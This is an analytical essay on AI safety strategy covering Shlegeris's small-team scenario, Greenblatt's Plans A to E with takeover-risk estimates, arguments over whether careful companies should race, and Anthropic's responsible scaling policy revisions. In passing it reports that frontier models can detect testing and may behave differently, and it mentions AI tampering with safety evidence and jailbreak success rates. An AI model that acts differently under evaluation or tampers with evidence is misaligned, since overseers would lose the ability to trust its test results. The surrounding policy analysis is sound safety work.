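The rushed reasonable developer means fairly well but is too hurried to apply safeguards carefully. The rushed unreasonable developer is also incompetent at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. Shlegeris adds a regime of existential war, in which a developer or its government considers losing to its enemy as bad as an AI takeover, and so should take much greater risks.

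In Shlegeris's scenario, ten employees work for a rushed unreasonable developer that professes concern about AI risk but does not take misalignment very seriously. He assumes that, like many start-ups, the company lets people do work they have chosen themselves, so the ten have some freedom. But they have little political capital and have to make it easier for the company to tolerate them than to fire them.

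This limits what they can do. Their measures have to use few of the company's resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3 per cent of its computing power. The measures also have to be very easy for everyone else to comply with, because the company will reverse anything that makes a colleague's work harder. They can build something as complicated as they like if the complications stay inside their own team. Within these limits, they would try to gather evidence of danger, put safeguards in place and work on alignment, as a responsible developer would.

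How outsiders should help depends on the rest of the industry. If the careless company is clearly in the lead, Shlegeris thinks responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader could use over reducing the risks from their own models. If several companies are about level, he thinks the ten employees should work on preventing their own employer from causing a catastrophe and leave research that benefits everyone to people elsewhere. He usually advises safety staff not to leave a company that has very few of them, but makes an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would try to apply reasonable safeguards that one more makes much less difference.

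Readers disputed the 3 per cent. Ten people among about a thousand researchers are 1 per cent of the staff. One commenter, who had talked Shlegeris into a higher figure, argued that managers would often agree to obviously reasonable requests. Another put it at about 0.3 per cent, because the company would think the team's work less useful than its other research. A third thought 3 per cent was probably more than OpenAI had promised the team it set up in 2023 to work on controlling superintelligence, and said OpenAI had not kept that promise.

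OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it covers. At that rate, a team with 3 per cent of the company's computing power could monitor models using 15 per cent of it, if the team did nothing else. With 1 per cent it could cover models using 5 per cent, and with 0.3 per cent only 1.5 per cent. The team could cover more by checking only a sample, and the commenter who suggested 0.3 per cent still thought the team could do useful work with that share.

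That commenter objected mainly to the other limit, arguing that almost nothing useful leaves everyone's work as easy as before, because large companies' systems are complicated and even getting the information for a safety measure means bothering other people. Someone suggested in reply that this view relied too much on experience at Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. The commenter later conceded that the team could check the company's internal use of its models after the fact without burdening people much, especially if the checks also produced information the company wanted.

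Other readers worried that the company might keep its teams apart, so that the ten never saw the riskiest work. They also worried that it might stop hiring people concerned about misalignment. With enough help from AI, it could also give its most advanced project to a handful of trusted people. A defender of the scenario agreed that at least some of the ten would need more political skill than most safety researchers have.

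All of this was informed opinion, and nobody gave an example of such a team at work. Still, the two sides agreed more than they seemed to, since both thought some monitoring was practical. If the sceptic is right about everything else, the ten would do best to use research on safeguards that also benefit their colleagues. Another reader similarly pointed out that some safety measures also improve the product.

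### Plans A to E

Shlegeris developed many of these ideas with Ryan Greenblatt, his colleague at Redwood. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) arranges them on a scale of five plans, one more than the title lists. Political will falls from each plan to the next, which leaves less time for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
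| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for focused safety work | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading developer, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a developer | What it can do with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

With less time, people have to hand over management of AI development to AIs sooner and with less preparation. Plan A allows a slow and controlled approach. Under Plan C the company aims for a quick, possibly rough handover, and under Plan D the small team tries to get useful research out of the models and make the handover plausibly safe. Under Plan E the main job is to increase political will. Plan A is close to the deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*, though some of the other letters refer to different plans there.

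Greenblatt estimated a 7 per cent risk of AI takeover under Plan A, 45 per cent under Plan D and 75 per cent under Plan E. According to the 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he has since raised the figure for Plan A to about 19 per cent. Moving from D to A would therefore remove 26 percentage points of risk, down from 38. Moving from E to D would remove 30, if the figure for E still holds. On these numbers, having a few committed people inside the companies would reduce risk about as much as a treaty, which supports Shlegeris's remark that ten such people are much better than none. But Plan D describes a world in which such teams are common, so a team at one company would remove only part of the 30 points.

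Greenblatt concluded that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. To illustrate the reasoning with invented probabilities, if there were a 40 per cent chance of ending up in Plan D and a 5 per cent chance of Plan A, work that lowered the risk under Plan D by 2 percentage points would lower the overall risk by 0.8 points. Work that was useful only under Plan A would have to lower the risk there by 16 points to do as much good, but the original estimate of that risk was only 7 per cent.

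The comparison changes if the work shifts the world from one plan to another. On the newer figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.26 points, so a campaign that moved about three points would do as much good as the work on Plan D. Someone who accepts all the estimates still has to decide whether the campaign or the work on Plan D is easier to achieve.

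Plan C is for a company that cares about safety but has competitors. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft that Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote for such a company, as a supplement to their scenario. They assume that competitors will overtake it within 1 to 12 months and that its leaders would make very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Unlike Magma, this company tends to carry on and will accept a large chance of AI takeover to improve its chances of winning.

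Greenblatt and Larsen recommend that this company go ahead in some situations despite substantial risk, because others pose greater risks. They think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely result, and they expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than the plan recommends. This is more pessimistic than the 2025 scale suggests, since Plan C should be safer than Plan D, which the scale puts at 45 per cent.

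Greenblatt and Larsen also consider the option that Clymer gave Magma, in which the leader stops improving its models and lets others overtake it. The company could then put all its resources into safety research and share the results with the new leader, and its sacrifice would show governments that it was serious. Competitors might not use the research successfully, though Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this argument may be self-serving. They think it quite unlikely that a company would step back, since chief executives will push to stay ahead, so they have written their plan for a company that probably won't. Yet they find it quite plausible that people will one day see stepping back as obviously right. They compare it to refusing to take part in the Holocaust, which was right even though others would have taken the refuser's place.

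### Whether planning for low will makes it more likely

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that Greenblatt's scale treats political will as fixed, although people could try to change it. Its author discloses a conflict of interest, since he runs CeSIA, a think tank that tries to do so.

One of the essay's stories shows how a low expectation can help to fulfil itself. About ten organisations prepared a joint submission to an international consultation on AI. Most of them had signed a public call for red lines, limits that no AI developer should cross. They worried that senior officials would dismiss the whole submission if it named a risk the officials did not believe in. The final text referred repeatedly to unacceptable risks and named none, not even cyberattacks. CeSIA declined to sign it and sent its own submission. The organisations' guess about how officials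 would react was defensible, but an official who did not already know of a risk would not have learned of it from the joint text.

The essay also counts how few people raise the subject. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, about 7 per cent mentioned something like loss of control, and under 1 per cent discussed it in terms of extinction or human disempowerment. This is weaker evidence than the story, because many of the organisations that made submissions may not share the worry. The United States has about 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate, and the essay's author would like at least as many advocates as researchers.

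However, raising political will is slow. The essay cites research in which long doorstep conversations, a method with some of the best evidence behind it, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. By its count, 40 members of Congress, or about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed highly capable AI or the loss of control over it by mid-2026. That number was doubling every five and a half months, but only about three members had gone much further than discussion. Someone who expected dangerous models within two years could reasonably have planned for most of Congress to do nothing.

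Shlegeris thought people usually made the opposite error and planned too much for a responsible developer with a large lead. One of his readers, who had argued for years that human-level AI would arrive between 2026 and 2028, complained that people kept planning for the 2030s because plans for a shorter period were harder to write. People can plan for developers that will do little and still try to change that. Shlegeris wants the ten employees to collect evidence that would persuade others, although a reader pointed out that a careless employer might stop them from publishing it.

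Political will can also rise suddenly. thezvi uses the Covid pandemic to argue for preparing plans that look politically impossible. In January 2020, almost nobody expected months of lockdown or trillions of dollars in cash payments, but governments introduced both soon afterwards. Better planning in those first weeks would have been extremely valuable, even though most people would have ignored it. The essay on political will gives a cautionary example. When Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed governments, CeSIA tried to use the moment to explain other dangers but was too slow, and the officials it met were mostly concerned only with cyberattacks.

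*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues for covering several possible futures before detailing any one of them. The few large differences between futures matter most, because each broad possibility is far more probable than any detailed story. The paper's model is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which sets out the conditions under which each of four futures could end well. They prefer the future in which countries build the means to halt AI development and then use them. That future also depends on the fewest conditions. Such a report shows readers what the present situation lacks as well as what to do in it.

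Whether a plan for low will does harm depends partly on who reads it. The ten employees cannot choose how much their company cares, so advice that assumes it is careless does not excuse them from anything. The same assumption lets the chief executive, who can choose, treat that choice as a fixed fact. Greenblatt and Larsen's company is a harder case, because its leaders are the intended readers and the plan assumes that they want to win. Advice to them should therefore first explain what each option they are likely to reject would achieve, including letting a rival overtake them, and then cover what they should do if they refuse.

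## Whether to build on the companies already doing safety work

Clymer's plan for Magma and the plan by Greenblatt and Larsen for a company with rivals both start with a careful company that is already training frontier models. Some people think no careful company should train them, while others think such companies are the best resource available to people worried about AI.

Anthropic defends its own position in *Claude's Constitution*, which it published in January 2026 to explain how its AI model, Claude, should act and why. Anthropic believes that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but it develops AI itself as "a calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

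Anthropic thinks "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to whether AI systems have moral status. It says it works in a "nonideal environment" of competition, limited time and resources, and immature science. It admits that it is not creating Claude "the way an idealized actor would in an idealized world", but takes full responsibility for its actions. It also apologises to Claude for any unnecessary harm, in case Claude is the kind of being that can be harmed.

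Anthropic gives no odds for the bet and accepts that many good and reasonable people disagree with it. The case for it, and for building on companies like it, needs five claims:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI soon, whatever one careful company does.
2. A careful company at the frontier makes a catastrophe less likely.
3. Its presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel that benefit.
4. It will stay careful when care becomes expensive.
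5. Taking part is not wrong in itself.

Someone who is fairly confident of each of the five claims should be less confident of the whole bet, which depends on all of them. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33 per cent. The true figure would be higher because the claims are not independent, since a company that stops being careful probably stops lowering the risk too.

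### Whether somebody will build it anyway

One company cannot stop AI development by leaving, and even people who want to end the race accept this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

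Amodei went further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that, according to Quartz, described a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He still thought people could do something about the dangers, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Even if one company cannot stop AI development, it doesn't follow that nobody can. Later in 2026 Amodei asked Congress for rules on pacing, which would be pointless if governments could not change the speed of development.

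Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treat superintelligence as something governments can choose to prevent. They point out that Elon Musk has explained his own part in the race by saying it would happen without him. If several companies reason this way, each can be right that the others would continue without it. The outcome they predict then results from their combined decisions, which no single company made.

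The proposed coalition, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models. The ban would cover new models as large as DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

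The coalition would also restrict some research, which the proposal concedes is normally a bad idea. It estimates that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year as methods improve. After two more years of research, a permitted run of 10^24 operations would therefore match a run of 9 × 10^24 today, more than twice the size of DeepSeek-R1's. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years' progress at that rate.

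Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction ought to be reason enough. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as support grows. Like Kokotajlo, they rely on leaders changing their minds, and they offer little evidence that this will happen beyond the size of the risk.

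Supporters of a halt can still want a careful company at the frontier until the halt begins. But they should expect that company to help bring the halt about, or at least not to get in the way. A company that convinces lawmakers that powerful AI is inevitable makes it more likely.

### What a careful company adds

A careful company at the frontier can share safety methods and evidence of danger, and it can study the newest models before anyone else. Anthropic adds that commercial success pays for its research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

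Jade Leung made a broader argument in a 2018 talk, published as *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019). She thought states were badly placed to lead while the rules for AI were still taking shape. They write laws that treat technology as fixed, and they know too little about it, so they either clamp down out of fear or do too little too late. Companies have the experts, see new information as it arrives and already operate across borders. DNA synthesis companies voluntarily began screening customers' orders for malicious uses, and US policy followed a couple of years later.

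Leung expected that if some companies led well, others would follow. A questioner mentioned a case where this had not happened. After its engineers protested, Google had said it would not sell AI to the government, but Microsoft had said it would. Leung replied that some companies plausibly care a lot about such questions and others do not, and that the others can get away with not caring.

The talk is now of historical interest because lawmakers have since acted. The European Union passed its AI Act, which covers every sector, and South Korea and Colorado passed their own AI laws. According to Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), California's SB 53 created the first mandatory incident reporting for frontier models.

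States can legislate on AI, but their record supports some of Leung's doubts. By early 2025, only three of the EU's 27 members had named both national authorities required by the AI Act, and the EU has since delayed some key obligations. In the United States, a January 2025 presidential order revoked earlier federal safety requirements, a political choice that technical expertise would not necessarily have changed.

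Leung never thought companies could govern AI on their own. They cannot pass laws, and she wanted outside organisations to check whether they comply. Her argument supports letting companies go first, under public scrutiny, during a period that is now largely over.

Advocates of a halt have a more basic objection to the idea that careful companies lower the risk. They think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so a careful company that built one would be in nearly as much danger as a careless one. In the earlier example, the careless rival's risk was 20 per cent. If the careful company's own risk were 18 per cent instead of 5, carrying on would be worthwhile only if it brought the rival's risk below about 2.4 per cent, rather than below about 16 (0.18 + 0.82 × 0.024 is roughly 0.20). People who disagree about companies like Anthropic often disagree mainly about how much a company's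 care reduces the risk.

### What it costs in speed

A company that depends on commercial success has to offer models about as capable as its rivals' or lose its customers. Each good model it releases pushes its rivals to match it. If Kokotajlo is right that Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones, they can also learn from these models. The company's defenders reply that its rivals were racing anyway, so one more competitor makes little difference.

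The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). He imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit feels innocent, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when a harm is a matter of degree, people who contribute to it are responsible for their share, even if nobody could detect that share on its own.

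If ten companies each bring dangerous AI forward by five weeks, together they bring it forward by nearly a year. On Glover's principle, the careful company has to count its five weeks as a harm. But that harm might be small, as a student objected in *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from an ethics course at Pomona College. Everyone in Los Angeles adds to the polluted air, but nobody adds much, so a person's share of the harm may not show that they do wrong.

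Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on the size of each. Suppose that each extra year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that the careful company's research and example lower it by 3. The company then reduces the risk overall as long as it brings dangerous AI forward by less than 18 months. Bringing it forward by five weeks would raise the risk by only about 0.2 points. Nobody can measure these quantities, because nobody can observe the same world without the company. In that world, its staff would have worked elsewhere, some at universities or in governments and some at rivals, which they might have made faster or more careful.

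### Staying careful, and who shapes the rules

Quartz takes Amodei's essay to imply that the prize is so attractive that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. If that is right, it supports the claim that somebody will build powerful AI soon, but it also applies to Amodei's own company, Anthropic. A defender of Anthropic has to explain why it is an exception or support some outside constraint that makes trust less necessary. The most obvious evidence on whether it is an exception is its record of keeping promises, including its 2026 rewrite of its safety policy.

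Leung did not rely on good intentions. She assumed that companies care about profit and argued that profit could lead them towards what the public wants:

- Companies that ignore the public interest get expensive rules, such as the blanket bans and export controls that biotechnology companies faced in the United States. It is cheaper to do early what a good regulator would have demanded.
- Companies that offend the public lose customers and staff.
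- Companies need a stable world to sell things in.

The argument about expensive rules works only if the company expects regulators to act in the public interest. Otherwise it can more cheaply persuade them to ask for less. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Leung saw companies' strong interest in shaping the rules as a reason for hope, but critics of corporate power see that interest as the problem. The argument about a stable world has a different gap, because all the companies need the world to survive, but each may believe that its own restraint would not save it.

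In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues argue that AI governance should confront the interests of capital instead of accommodating them. They think large companies treat fines as a minor running cost, so they would rather regulators suspended harmful systems, forced companies to redesign them and excluded offenders from public contracts. They also want limits on lobbying and on moves between government and industry jobs, and they want states to fund their own computing power and AI laboratories, much as they fund public broadcasters. Like the advocates of a halt, they deny that technological change is inevitable, but they mainly want a different kind of AI under democratic control.

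People who want to work with the companies could accept many of these measures, especially those on lobbying. It is less clear who would confront the companies. If they have shaped policy as thoroughly as Ericson and colleagues believe, the same governments are unlikely to pass laws against them, so the proposal idealises the state's motives much as *AI 2040: Plan A* idealises one president's. Public control would not guarantee good uses either, and Ericson and colleagues themselves warn against public spending on military AI and predictive policing. Still, the earlier warning about proposing only what developers would accept supports their case for confrontation.

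### "If I don't, someone else will"

Some people would reject a career at even the most careful developer on principle, as they would reject work on weapons. Glover discussed a scientist who is offered work on chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work but points out, correctly, that somebody else will take the job. Glover noticed that if this excuse works, it can defend almost any wrong, because somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or torturer. Yet he found the excuse very hard to refute if people should judge acts by their consequences.

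A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The philosopher David Lyons argued that this changes nothing once the question includes all the relevant facts. It becomes "What if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally good one would otherwise take it?", and the answer is again that little would change. Following a version of the test that leaves out what other people will do can lead to disaster. A country that faced armed enemies and disarmed because everyone ought to might be destroyed, and a careful developer that pauses alone risks the same trouble.

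Glover thought it more promising to look at side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do useful work instead, while accepting it would make the research look more respectable to colleagues. Refusing on moral grounds also does a little to change opinion, and leaves the scientist free to campaign against the work without seeming a hypocrite. Glover also considered a scientist who takes the job intending to work as slowly as possible without getting fired, and warned that the habit of deceit might spread to the rest of that person's life. An obscure scientist with a family to support and no other offers might still do better by accepting, but a refusal by somebody as well known as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal.

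In this respect a frontier developer is more like Russell than like the obscure scientist, since governments, investors and rivals all watch what it does. If Anthropic left the race and explained why, it might persuade others to slow down, or its rivals might hire its staff and take its customers. Glover called effects that feed on themselves spirals, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. He observed that people often cannot tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will go, so a developer could badly overestimate or underestimate the effect of leaving.

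Other people would refuse whatever the consequences. Glover named this view after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover worried that people who follow this principle keep their own hands clean while others will probably suffer the consequences. He illustrated this with Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. If the traveller shoots one, the soldiers will free the rest. Williams thought it was not obvious that the traveller should accept. Glover thought that refusing would be wrong, though he could admire the character of someone who could not bring himself to shoot.

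A careful AI company is closer to the traveller than to the weapons scientist, because it hopes to improve the outcome as well as fill a place that somebody else would otherwise fill. But the traveller knows that nineteen people will live, while the company has only a rough estimate of the good it will do. The prisoners in Williams's story also beg the traveller to accept, whereas most of the people who would bear the risk from the company's models have not been asked.

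### Who authorised the companies

Rost applied six criteria from political theory to six existing arrangements, most of them for governing AI, and rated each arrangement on each criterion as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The companies' voluntary commitments failed on four of the six. One was legitimacy, which concerns what gives anyone the right to make decisions for other people. The commitments failed on it because the companies write them, decide which risks matter, choose the tests and interpret the results. Another was what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls non-domination, meaning that nobody should hold unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives.

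The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably differ on borderline cases. The facts behind the legitimacy rating are easier to agree on, including that no legislature has authorised a company to decide how much risk of catastrophe everyone should run.

A defender could reply that inventors have never needed the public's permission, only to obey the law. That is a fair answer for a product whose buyers accept the risk and can sue if it harms them, but a poor one for a catastrophe that harms billions of people who never bought anything and whom no court could compensate, such as the girl in Azerbaijan whom Bostrom and colleagues imagined.

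The same challenge applies to a halt. The council governing the agreement would begin with two members, the United States and China, and the coalition could pressure countries that refused to join, starting with sanctions. Rost finds a similar fault in the nuclear regime, in which five powers keep weapons that they forbid to others. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, one to ten people would probably control superintelligence. With a halt, American voters could at least replace one of the two governments on the council.

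### Knowledge without authority

Even if all five claims are true, they show only that a careful company should be at the frontier, not that it should decide for everyone else when a model is safe enough. People can use a company's knowledge by requiring it to report what it finds, run tests and explain its reasoning, without giving it the authority to make the final decision. The same is true of the organisations that check the companies.

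| Actor | Main source of its knowledge | What it can decide about a product |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Its own models and staff | When to train and release, within few legal limits |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Whatever access the developer allows | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever access developers allow | Nothing |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for medical devices | Manufacturers' evidence and its own reviewers | Whether to approve, restrict or recall a device |

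The FDA has a useful way of drawing on manufacturers' knowledge while keeping the authority to decide. Some medical devices that use AI change after they go on sale. Manufacturers can submit a plan that specifies the changes they expect to make, and the FDA decides which of these are acceptable and which need a new review. The Federal Aviation Administration came closer to handing over its authority when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX.

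The authority given to evaluators such as METR should not exceed what their tests can establish. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost reports that frontier models can detect with up to 80 per cent accuracy that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. A finding of danger is therefore a good reason to hold back a release, while a clean result is a much weaker reason to allow one. A law could require an official review when tests find danger, without treating a clean result as permission to release the model.

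The UK AI Security Institute knows a good deal about frontier models and publishes reports and free testing software. But ministers set it up without legislation and narrowed its remit within 15 months, and as of early 2026 it could not make a company hand over a model, change it or delay its release. If a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament. An Act of Parliament could give the institute both the power to compel companies and the democratic authorisation it lacks. A smaller step would be to require it to report every refusal. This would use its knowledge without giving it any power over releases.

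Keeping knowledge and authority apart is harder in practice, because officials who get all their facts from a company will tend to decide as the company would. They can depend on it less by hearing from evaluators and whistleblowers, or by building public laboratories, as Ericson and colleagues propose. They can also choose rules that need less inside knowledge. As Rost points out, nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people they inspect. Officials could similarly check limits on chips and training runs, whether under a halt or under Kokotajlo's cap on computing power. These limits would stop some harmless models and perhaps let through a dangerous one. To tell harmless models from dangerous ones, officials would still need people who understand the models, most of whom work for the companies.

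## Anthropic's 2026 split between its own plans and industry-wide recommendations

Anthropic has published nine versions of its responsible scaling policy since September 2023. They form a fairly detailed record, which offers some evidence about whether a careful company stays careful when caution becomes expensive. In version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic stopped promising to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what other developers did. It now lists what it plans to do itself separately from what it thinks every developer should do.

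### What the earlier policies promised

Anthropic built the first policy out of if-then commitments. If a model could do something dangerous, such as help somebody make a biological weapon, the company would put stricter safeguards in place before going further. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 dealt mainly with people of modest means and expertise who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, planning to fill in the details once it knew more. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

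Read literally, this requires the company to stop if it has to, and does not mention rivals. Some people inside Anthropic read it that way too, including Evan Hubinger, who titled an October 2023 essay *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*.

Yet the idea had come with an exception from the start. When METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed such policies in September 2023, it suggested that a company could include an escape clause allowing it to continue if others rushed ahead while it slowed down, as long as it was open about doing so. Anthropic's first policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the 2024 version went much further, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without comparable ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little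 to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

So people who read the summary saw an unconditional promise, and people who read the footnotes saw a conditional one.

Anthropic (2026) has since explained that it hoped the policy would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and lead other companies to copy the policy in what it calls a race to the top. Whenever a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade companies and governments to act. It also hoped that by the time the safeguards became too hard for one company to implement alone, governments would have seen the danger and would help.

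These hopes were fairly realistic about Anthropic's own motives, since a company that fully trusted itself would not need a rule to push it. They were much less realistic about knowledge and compliance, because they depended on the tests giving clear answers and on other people responding to them.

Anthropic had also been loosening the details of its commitments. In 2024 it extended the interval between its full rounds of tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It gave a technical reason each time. The May 2025 change made some sense because the main danger at ASL-3 was many people misusing an unguarded model,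 and theft by a few employees would not much affect that. But when a company keeps adjusting its promises shortly before it has to meet them, even for good reasons, its remaining promises become harder to rely on.

### The grey zone

Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting and published his own defence of it on the day version 3.0 appeared. He had helped METR develop the original idea, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he knows the subject well and is far from neutral. His argument runs roughly like this:

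1. A published commitment does good mainly by making a company do difficult safety work sooner than it otherwise would.
2. It does this when the goal is ambitious but the staff can see a way to reach it.
3. Some goals in the old policy were ambitious and out of reach. No company acting alone can protect its models from the best-resourced states.
4. As models improve, they enter a grey zone, where the company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high either.
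5. If crossing a threshold means stopping until the company meets an unreachable goal, its staff come under pressure to judge that the model has not crossed it. In the grey zone they can nearly always find grounds for that judgement.
6. If the company stops anyway, it will struggle to persuade others to stop, because it cannot show that the risk is high.
7. It therefore does more good by promising what it can do, publishing what it thinks everyone should do, and reporting openly on the gap.

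His main success story is resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model past its safeguards. ASL-3 required this resistance, Anthropic had some idea how to achieve it, and teams across the company gave it priority because a launch depended on it. They built classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. In tests Anthropic published in early 2025, 86 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against an unguarded model and 4.4 per cent against a guarded one. Some other companies have since built similar filters to block help with biological weapons, which Anthropic counts as a sign of its influence. These filters may also mean that companies will build such protections without so strict a promise.

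There is good evidence for the grey zone. In biology, Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests that its staff can run quickly, so the company can't make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, the company has released stronger models. Judging whether a model can automate AI research is also hard. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

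The claim about pressure has less evidence behind it. Karnofsky could observe the pressure from inside, but outsiders can't check his account, and the published record partly contradicts it. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it. But ASL-3 was a manageable burden. For the highest level, Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged security against the most capable states' top-priority operations to be "currently not possible". So Anthropic erred on the side of caution in the easier case, and changed the policy before it had to decide whether to accept a heavier burden.

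Changing the pledge early makes some sense. A company that expects to break a promise does better to withdraw it than to wait, for much the same reason that Professor Procrastinate should decline the review. Withdrawing it avoids a broken promise but does nothing for the people the promise would have protected.

Anthropic argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely. This is another case of the second-best problem, and the argument depends on how much risk would remain if one developer paused alone. Anthropic does not quantify the risk either way.

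### Two columns

The new policy centres on a table with a row for each of four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily, and AI that automates research. Each row gives a capability threshold, Anthropic's own plans, and what it thinks a frontier developer ought to be able to show. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, took effect on 8 July and calls the industry recommendations a "north star" for Anthropic's planning and policy work.

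The split makes little difference to two of the rows. For known kinds of weapon and for misaligned systems, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own industry-wide standard, but doesn't guarantee it. It states no such expectation for new kinds of weapon or for automated research, where stopping would be most expensive and a developer would have to defend against well-resourced attackers, including states in the case of automated research.

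The row on automated research matters most at the end of 2026. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. It has revised its definition of dramatic acceleration twice. Version 3.0 described a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. It was unclear whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the pace of progress, which is harder because twice the research effort doesn't generally produce twice the progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the pace.

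Doubling the pace of progress here means making two ordinary years' gains in one year. If developers in an ordinary year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and use it three times as efficiently, they make a ninefold gain. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain, which a developer at double the pace would make in one. Anthropic has to observe or expect this doubling, and it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, caused a substantial part of it. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

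Version 3.4 also clarified the threshold in a way that narrows it. If progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold, then AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been. The threshold is still not met, because the pace is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that progress might continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a fair definition of runaway self-improvement, but it means that AI could be responsible for half of all progress without meeting the threshold.

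Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to complete "moonshot" security projects. It will keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious conduct by human or AI insiders. It will also assess its models' alignment systematically and become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. It will publish reports on all this work, which outside experts will review.

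Under the industry-wide recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make anyone, even a team backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument must also cover malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive. The developer must also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

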